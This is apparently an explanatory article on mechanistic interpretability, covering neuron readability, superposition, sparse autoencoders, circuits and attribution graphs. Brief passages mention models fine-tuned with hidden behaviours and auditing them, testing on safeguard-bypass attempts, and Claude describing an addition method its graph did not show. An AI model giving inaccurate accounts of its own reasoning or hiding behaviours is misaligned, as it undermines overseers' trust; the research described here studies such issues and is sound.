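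- **Writing new text.** Using the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also fired for Utah. The judge would also raise many false alarms for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind, there would be about 50 false alarms for every correct one. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Simulation requires predicting the activation at each token, and writing new text tests whether the description captures what drives the neuron, not just what tends to occur near it.

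### Three objections to neurons

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts are spread over many neurons. They focused on what neurons add to the residual stream.

On the first point, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron shows how the rate can be this low even when the inputs vary widely. The result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single role, because it counts individual cases and would miss a neuron that adds one concept in one text and a different one in another. A neuron can only add multiples of w, which limits how much its output can vary. But w and −w may mean different things, and later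 layers may use different parts of the same vector in different contexts. The 1% figure also depends on using the J-lens to interpret vectors.

To test whether layers use different representations, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, as one would hope if all layers read from and write to one residual stream. An analyst therefore doesn't have to work out a new code for each layer.

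The third objection was partly right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are distributed across them. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. A person can therefore interpret most of them individually, but usually can't delete a fact by removing just one.

### How many neurons a model needs

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were ordinary ("dense") models and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

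In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
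| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

With a ten-word description for each neuron, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take almost 2.9 million words. That length comes from the number of neurons and doesn't imply that any particular one is hard to understand. An explanation of one aspect of a prediction can be much shorter, as with the six "an" neurons.

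The dense models also needed far more of their neurons than the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Part of the gap arises because Goodfire counted only the neurons in the chosen experts. Its test kept 320 of those 4,096 neurons, but it also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. When the researchers ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough, which is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

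Mixture-of-experts models may also look cleaner because of their routers. If a router sent only numbers to an expert, every neuron in that expert would fire only on numbers, whatever its weights. Neurons in experts do look unusually selective, since their strongest activations fall on few different tokens. But when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. The researchers haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

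The router is part of the model, so a neuron that receives only numbers does respond only to numbers when the model runs. This helps in interpreting that neuron, but it is a weaker reason to expect equally readable neurons in dense models.

### Whether the results hold for unusual text

Percentiles, modes and average losses all depend on the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this choice determines how hard interpretation is. Researchers first set out to interpret language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, but a description that fits a neuron on familiar text may not hold elsewhere. The post suggests testing descriptions on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.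 It also proposes that, at minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

This is a fair objection to claims about neurons in general. A neuron might do one thing in ordinary web pages and another in a kind of text that makes up a millionth of the sample. A study of the neuron's most common modes would probably miss the second behavior.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find the behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

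### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Even if most neurons are readable, a network may use concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski's two-word phrases may be an example. The neuron matched with a phrase was almost never most active on that phrase, but a transcoder had a unit that was most active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the rate for neurons was 20.1%, much higher than in dense models.

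Groups of neurons fill only part of this gap so far. Shilov and colleagues searched 10 million prompts for neurons that repeatedly work together and found thousands of groups like the "an" neurons. On new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The remaining cases may involve larger groups or groups the search missed.

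Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the model activated three polysemantic neurons, each of which also responds to other things, and they found no neuron for "red". The transcoder's units for "red" each combined two to four neurons. When such a unit was active, the activations of a neuron it drew on formed a clear cluster, separate from that neuron's other uses. The combination was easier to interpret than any single neuron in it, although Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model treats the combination as a unit.

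## Features and superposition

When a neuron responds to both cars and cats, researchers usually say that it mixes two features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents separately, usually as a direction in activation space. This definition leaves open what counts as separate, and the dispute over whether neurons are readable depends partly on the answer.

### What counts as a feature

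Researchers have used "feature" in at least four senses, which disagree about whether "car or cat" could be a single feature:

| A feature is … | "Car" | "Car or cat" |
|---|---|---|
| A property that people can name | Yes | Doubtful |
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes |
| An independent unit of the representation | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
| What a network would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons | Probably | Probably not |

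Researchers find features by noticing something familiar in the inputs that activate a neuron, so requiring a feature to have a name fits their method. But the requirement makes the definition depend on human vocabulary. A chess program that plays better than any person may track properties of a position that no player has a word for. This definition would exclude those properties, however much the program relied on them.

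If any function of the input counts as a feature, then no neuron is polysemantic, because a neuron that fires for cars, cats and scissors represents the single feature "car, cat or scissors".

Whether something is an independent unit depends on how the network uses it. Suppose a neuron responds to both cars and cats. If later layers use it only to detect things often found in a driveway, without distinguishing cars from cats, then "car or cat" is one unit. If they combine it with other neurons to distinguish the two, cars and cats are separate units. Researchers can test this by changing one candidate feature and checking whether the network still handles the other normally, but they need to find the candidates first.

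In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly had in mind the definition of a feature as something a large enough network would give its own neuron, though they warned against settling on any definition too early. A network with enough neurons probably wouldn't use the same one for cars and cats, but it might not have a neuron for "car" either. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into neurons for particular kinds. "Car" would then be a feature of the small network but perhaps not of the large one.

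Some properties don't fit on a single direction. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, networks represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops, and the years of history as a smooth curve. Seven points on a circle need only two dimensions, so one could count the days as seven features that share two dimensions, or as one two-dimensional feature, "day of the week". The number of features in a network therefore depends partly on how one defines a feature.

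### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. This explains why some neurons are polysemantic. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features, each feature can't have its own neuron.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Overlap between features causes interference: one active feature makes others look slightly active. This does little harm if the features are sparse, or rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues describe a network that overlaps features this way as a noisy simulation of a much larger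 one in which every feature has its own neuron.

They tested the idea on a toy model, a network so small that they could work out what it does. Its input is a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Written out for a single feature, the formula is

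xᵢ′ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The term with xᵢ is the feature's own value, and the sum is the interference from the other features. The interference is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but all n directions can be perpendicular only if n is no larger than m. Otherwise, the model can still correctly output zero for an absent feature in two cases. If the interference is negative, ReLU sets the output to zero. If it is positive but small, a negative bias can push the total below zero, and ReLU again outputs zero.

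Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

### Two features in one number

In the smallest case, the model has to store two features in a single number. It can give them the weights +1 and −1, with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | Stored number h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
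| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery is exact when at most one feature is active and fails when both are. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, then out of 10,000 inputs, about 9,801 have neither feature, 198 have exactly one, and 1 has both.

Without the ReLU, the input (0.8, 0) would come out as (0.8, −0.8), so the model would be wrong whenever either feature was active. If the two features were equally important, the loss would be twice what it would be if the model dropped one of them. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

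We can calculate when storing both features is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that each feature is active, and let I₁ and I₂ be their importances, with I₂ the smaller. We keep the biases at zero.

- **Dropping the less important feature.** The model is wrong whenever this feature is active. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is I₂p/3.
- **Storing both.** The model is wrong only when both are active, which has probability p². Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. The loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6.

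Storing both is better if p < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂). When one feature is ten times as important as the other, the crossover is at about 18%:

| How often each feature is active | Loss if the model drops the lesser feature | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0167 | 0.0458 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.00033 | 0.000018 |

Sparsity favours superposition because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, the probability that the feature is active, while the loss from overlap is proportional to p². Importance matters because overlap also increases the loss on the more important feature, which outweighs the benefit of representing a feature of very little importance.

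A trained model can also adjust its biases, which moves the crossover somewhat. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models across a wide range of sparsity and importance and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them: the model ignored the extra feature, stored both in superposition, or gave the whole dimension to the extra feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trained models to store 20 features in five numbers, with each feature 70% as important as the one before it. When all the features were always active, the model kept the five most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the model stored more of them, and the most important ones were the last to share dimensions.

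When a model represented five equally important features with two numbers, and each feature was active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature has a value of 1 and the rest are 0, the totals before the bias are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 reduces the two totals of 0.31 to zero, and ReLU sets the negative totals to zero. The active feature is left at 0.69, which larger weights and a correspondingly more negative bias can bring back to 1. But a feature with a value of 0.5 then comes out as about 0.28, so training has to balance removing interference against reproducing weak activations accurately.

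These experiments show that gradient descent can produce superposition. The researchers made up the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the model had stored. They also found that small networks can perform simple calculations on features in superposition, such as taking absolute values.

It is much less clear how far this applies to language models. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare its activations with. Most of the toy experiments used independent features, but real features often occur together. In the formula above, two features that are always active together would interfere badly if stored as +1 and −1. A language model also doesn't have to reproduce its features exactly, so it may tolerate small interference better than the toy model does and pack its features more tightly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar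 to their toy model.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even if the network has plenty of room. Suppose a small network has to multiply two independent inputs, x and y. ReLU neurons can't multiply directly, but they can approximate squares, and

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some neurons in such a network would depend on x + y, so they would fire if either input was large. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find neurons with two unrelated triggers. But the network represents only two quantities, in two dimensions, and their representations do not overlap.

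In this case, a change of axes recovers x and y completely, but under superposition there are more features than coordinates, so no change of axes can give every feature its own coordinate. One could also say that x + y is the real feature in the first case, and that the neuron looks polysemantic only because people think of x and y as the natural units.

Evidence for superposition has to show that the network has more features than dimensions, or that later layers can separate the things a neuron mixes.

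### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, interpreting a network requires finding overlapping directions that aren't known in advance. Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis can't do this, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues trace these to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, the study of how to write signals as combinations of a few elements from a large collection.

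A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. An encoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages active units. Each column of W_d is a direction in the original network's activation space, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature. They usually fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns. To label a unit, they read the texts that activate it most, as they do with neurons.

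The penalty is necessary because there are many ways to write h when f has more entries than h. For example, an autoencoder could write the activations (0.7, 0.7) using two units, one along each axis, with a total activation of 1.4, or using one unit along the diagonal, with an activation of 0.99. The penalty favours the diagonal unit, so the autoencoder will tend to learn one if such activations are common.

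The second half of the toy model, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), has the same form as an encoder. An autoencoder with two units and encoder weights 1 and −1 would therefore recover both features from the single number h. Like the toy model, it would fail when both features are active, because h then doesn't contain enough information to separate them.

Researchers showed that the method worked on small models, then scaled it up. In 2024, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* notes that this work was based on the superposition hypothesis and the idea that features are directions. The most famous unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with this unit set artificially high. The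 model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output about the bridge. It doesn't show that the model computes with that direction as a unit, because pushing the activations along any direction that overlaps with the one the model uses could have a similar effect.

### Problems with sparse autoencoders

Barez and colleagues list several known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some units never become active, and others duplicate each other. Three other faults, splitting, absorption and instability, matter most for the question of what a feature is.

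Features can split when the autoencoder is larger. A small autoencoder might have one unit for animals, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate units for dogs, cats and horses. Researchers choose the size, so they partly determine which features they find.

**Absorption.** Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and activates both whenever a text mentions a dog. An autoencoder with a unit for each direction would have a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. If its "dog" unit instead pointed halfway between the two, that unit alone could rebuild the same activations with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Because training penalises total activation, it favours this second solution. The "animal" unit then does not activate for dogs, so anyone using it to detect texts about animals would miss those about dogs, even though its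 strongest examples make it look like an ordinary animal unit.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights find partly different units. The starting weights shouldn't matter if an autoencoder simply uncovered the model's own features.

According to Méloux and colleagues, sparse autoencoders are among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This can happen because text has structure of its own, and even a random network gives similar activations to similar inputs. A readable unit may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

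Autoencoders also lose information. Researchers can measure how much by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how well the language model still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers who study circuits of these units have to insert several autoencoders at once, which may worsen the model's predictions further.

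The usual way of reporting the error hid this. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which rises to 10 when a layer's activations are set to zero and to 3.35 when the autoencoder replaces them. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, because it avoids 6.65 of the 7-point increase. But the remaining 0.35 can account for much of the difference between a mediocre language model and a very good one. Neel Nanda agreed with Bushnaq's basic point but replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do accurately.

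These faults removed much of the practical reason for preferring learned features to neurons, but they don't refute the superposition hypothesis. A network could have more features than dimensions even if autoencoders are a poor way to find them.

### Cammarata's challenge

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, revived the debate about neurons. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay starts with the example that introduced many researchers to superposition.

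In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, in which a clear car neuron in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and presented the circuit in *Zoom In* as an example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and interprets the connections as ordinary generalisation and composition. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one.

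This seems like a serious problem for the example, because the superposition account requires something to read "car" back out, just as the toy model's output reads x₁ and x₂ from h. If nothing does, the network isn't storing the feature there in any useful sense. But even if the best-known example is wrong, that doesn't show that superposition is rare, especially in language models.

Cammarata also re-examined a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the neuron detects a V shape they share. If so, the neuron represents one feature, though not one a person would think of when looking at the pictures.

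The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

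If the original layer was confusing because the network had too many features for its neurons, this change shouldn't have helped, since the number of neurons stayed the same. The result suggests that the confusion came mostly from faults in the architecture. The experiments with different sizes support this. Based on the toy model, a network with less room should combine unrelated features, because they rarely occur together and so interfere little. But Cammarata's small networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car.

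These networks classify images, though, and a language model has to handle far more distinct things, including names, facts, idioms and programming languages, so the pressure to pack features together could be much greater. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises the essay's further finding that layers forced down to very few neurons stayed interpretable instead of filling up with unrelated concepts.

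### Neurons that grow into related meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from its original meaning to nearby ones, and from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

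A neuron's weak activations are often responses to concepts related to its main one. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least readable neurons through training, and found that even these were expanding to respond to related concepts.

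On this account, a reader can learn something about one of a neuron's meanings from the others. This need not be true under superposition, because the network could have combined the features in many other ways that worked almost as well.

The essay gives these estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B:

| Neuron sides | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
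| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The 90% figure is evidence against neurons that mix many unrelated things. But because it counts sides instead of neurons, it doesn't rule out neurons that store a different feature on each side. The number h in the smallest toy model stores one feature as a positive value and another as a negative one. If a gated neuron did the same with "car" and "cat", each side would represent only one feature, so the neuron would look clean. It would still store two features in one dimension, which is the simplest form of superposition.

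A network can have readable neurons and still have superposition in its residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer but only 4,096 entries in its residual stream. If each neuron represented one clear and distinct thing, the stream would have to carry more features than it has dimensions. The toy model has the same arrangement, with overlapping features in h and one clean output for each feature. A reader might be able to ignore the overlap in the stream by working with the neurons on either side of it.

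### How other researchers reacted

According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the roughly 26,000-word essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year.

Others were more sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed much overall.

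Potts's remark about a hunch has had less force since November, when Tigges and colleagues published measurements of neurons in a related model. But Potts still seems right that knowing what a neuron represents doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together, and inneratom-ai found that large models need that many for a single token.

For the same reason, Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. In the comparison with computer programs, Cammarata claims that most of the variables already have clear meanings. Someone could know what every variable in an operating system stands for and still understand very little of what the system does. Cammarata has also said that some readers took the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

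### What evidence would settle the dispute

The two accounts of polysemantic neurons make different predictions, which researchers can test:

| Experiment | If networks pack unrelated features together | If neurons grow into related meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same model several times | Neurons combine different, unrelated things each time | The things a neuron combines are related every time |
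| Follow a neuron through training | New meanings can appear without any link to old ones | New meanings develop from earlier ones |
| Give a language model fewer neurons per layer | More neurons have unrelated meanings | Neurons represent broader concepts |
| Check what later layers read | They often recover concepts that no single neuron represents | They rarely do |

Cammarata has reported results for the second and third experiments, the most detailed of them from image models. The last experiment is probably the most important, because it tests how the network uses its neurons rather than how they look to people. It could show, for example, whether Gemma 3 4B treats as a unit the combination of neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for "red". According to Africa's summary of the essay, sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that holds in general, the learned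 features and the neurons would be largely the same.

The 90% estimate also needs an independent test, and inneratom-ai has announced one. The main difficulty is that people are good at finding connections, even between things that seem unrelated. Cars and cats seem unrelated until someone mentions the V shape. The test could control for this by mixing in fake neurons, each made by combining the passages that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons. If raters who didn't know which neurons were fake often found "related" meanings in those too, their judgements of the real ones would be weak evidence. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how weak an activation to consider.

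## Circuits: how the parts produce a behaviour together

Knowing what each part of a network represents doesn't explain how the parts produce a behaviour together. The three neurons in the equality test detect that v equals x only in combination. Researchers call such a group of parts, along with the connections between them, a circuit.

Arora and colleagues represent everything a network computes as a graph, in which the nodes are the network's parts and the edges show how strongly one part influences another. They define a circuit as a small piece of this graph that accounts for the network's behaviour on a particular task. In a language model, a neuron counts as a separate node at each position in the text, because it may matter at some positions and not others.

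This definition leaves open what the parts are, and the circuit looks different depending on the choice. The equality test has at least four descriptions:

| Parts | The circuit |
|---|---|
| Layers | One layer that feeds the next |
| Neurons | Three neurons with outgoing weights 1, −2 and 1 |
| Units of a sparse autoencoder | One unit that is active only when v equals x |
| Pieces of the weight matrices | One piece that copies v to three neurons, and one that combines the three |

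All four are accurate, but some explain more than others. The autoencoder gives the simplest circuit because its encoder can compute the weighted sum itself. Someone who looked only at that unit would learn that the network tests for equality, but not how it does so.

To check a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. They often set each ablated activation to its average over many inputs instead of zero, because later layers may rely on its usual level. If m measures how well the model does the task, then

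faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every node is ablated. Completeness uses the same formula, but with m(everything except the circuit) in place of m(circuit only). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

For example, a model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Suppose the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4 in the whole model, by 0 when everything is ablated, by 3.6 when only the circuit is left, and by 0.4 when only the circuit is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9, and its completeness, for which lower is better, is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The whole network would score perfectly on both measures, so a circuit must also be small to be useful.

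### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary ("dense") model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has hundreds or thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose neurons have very few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places in the residual stream.

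After the models learned to write Python code, the researchers gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node can be one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. Each edge between nodes is a single nonzero weight.

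The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the other neuron as its value. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, where it makes the matching closing mark more likely.

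The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. These are few enough for a person to inspect them all. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could eventually find such a circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task in advance.

### A circuit that predicted its own failures

Another task is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The model has to determine how many brackets are open. In the circuit the researchers found, one channel detects opening brackets. An attention head that attends about equally to all earlier tokens then averages this signal, and a head in a later layer compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model predicts "]]".

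An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |

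The numbers here are invented, but the model made both mistakes when Gao and colleagues tested it. The circuit predicted these errors, which the researchers hadn't used to find it, so they are strong evidence for the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, though long lists could be harder for other reasons.

The bracket counter is less tidy than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits other parts that have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

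### What sparse weights cost

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size makes it less capable. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to compete with the best dense ones.

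The method would be more useful if a sparse model could explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a channel that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models' representations correspond at least partly, but two edits don't establish that the whole dense model can be translated.

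Single weights in sparse models may also be interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. One weight in a model trained on children's stories mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

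A function passed if keeping the weight only where the function applied prevented at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and keeping it everywhere else prevented at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions. The researchers then tested the best function for each weight on new text:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
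|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Weights in the sparse one are about six times as likely to have a simple description by the strict measure. This is partly because removing a single weight from a dense model hardly changes anything, which leaves little to describe. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

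### Attribution graphs

Sparse training requires a new model, but in March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace circuits in existing models, including the commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLP layers together. Each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, researchers treat each unit as a feature.

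Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP layer's, and copy the attention shares and normalisation factors from the original model. The corrected model gives the same output as the original on that prompt.

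With the attention shares fixed, everything between one unit and the next is linear, as in the path expansion of a transformer without MLP layers. The total input to unit B is then a simple sum:

input to B = Σ (activation of A) × (weight from A to B) + errors + constant

The sum includes contributions from all earlier units and the input tokens. If unit A has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to unit B, A contributes 1.5 to the sum. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an edge. Even a short prompt activates very many units, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output and group similar ones by hand.

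### How Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph for "36 + 59 =" contains two main routes from the numbers to the answer:

1. Some units respond to the approximate sizes of the numbers. They activate units for a sum of around 92, which is close to the right answer but not exact.
2. Other units respond only to the last digits. A unit for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" activates units for a sum ending in 5.
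3. The last layers combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The usual school method first adds 6 and 9 to get 15, then writes the 5 and carries the 1. The graph contains no carrying step, although Claude described this method when the researchers asked how it had found the answer. The unit for 6 + 9 also became active in texts with no written sum, such as a citation whose year can be worked out from the journal's volume number.

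This graph shows much more than a list of active units would, because it identifies two intermediate results and how they combine. But a single transcoder unit represents the step from 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5, so the graph doesn't show which of Claude's own neurons carry out that step, or how.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph treats attention shares as given, so it shows what a head moved but not why it attended there, which is the most interesting part of an induction head. Later work by Anthropic explains attention scores using pairs of features, but Gao and colleagues point out that the results are often complicated because several heads share the computation.

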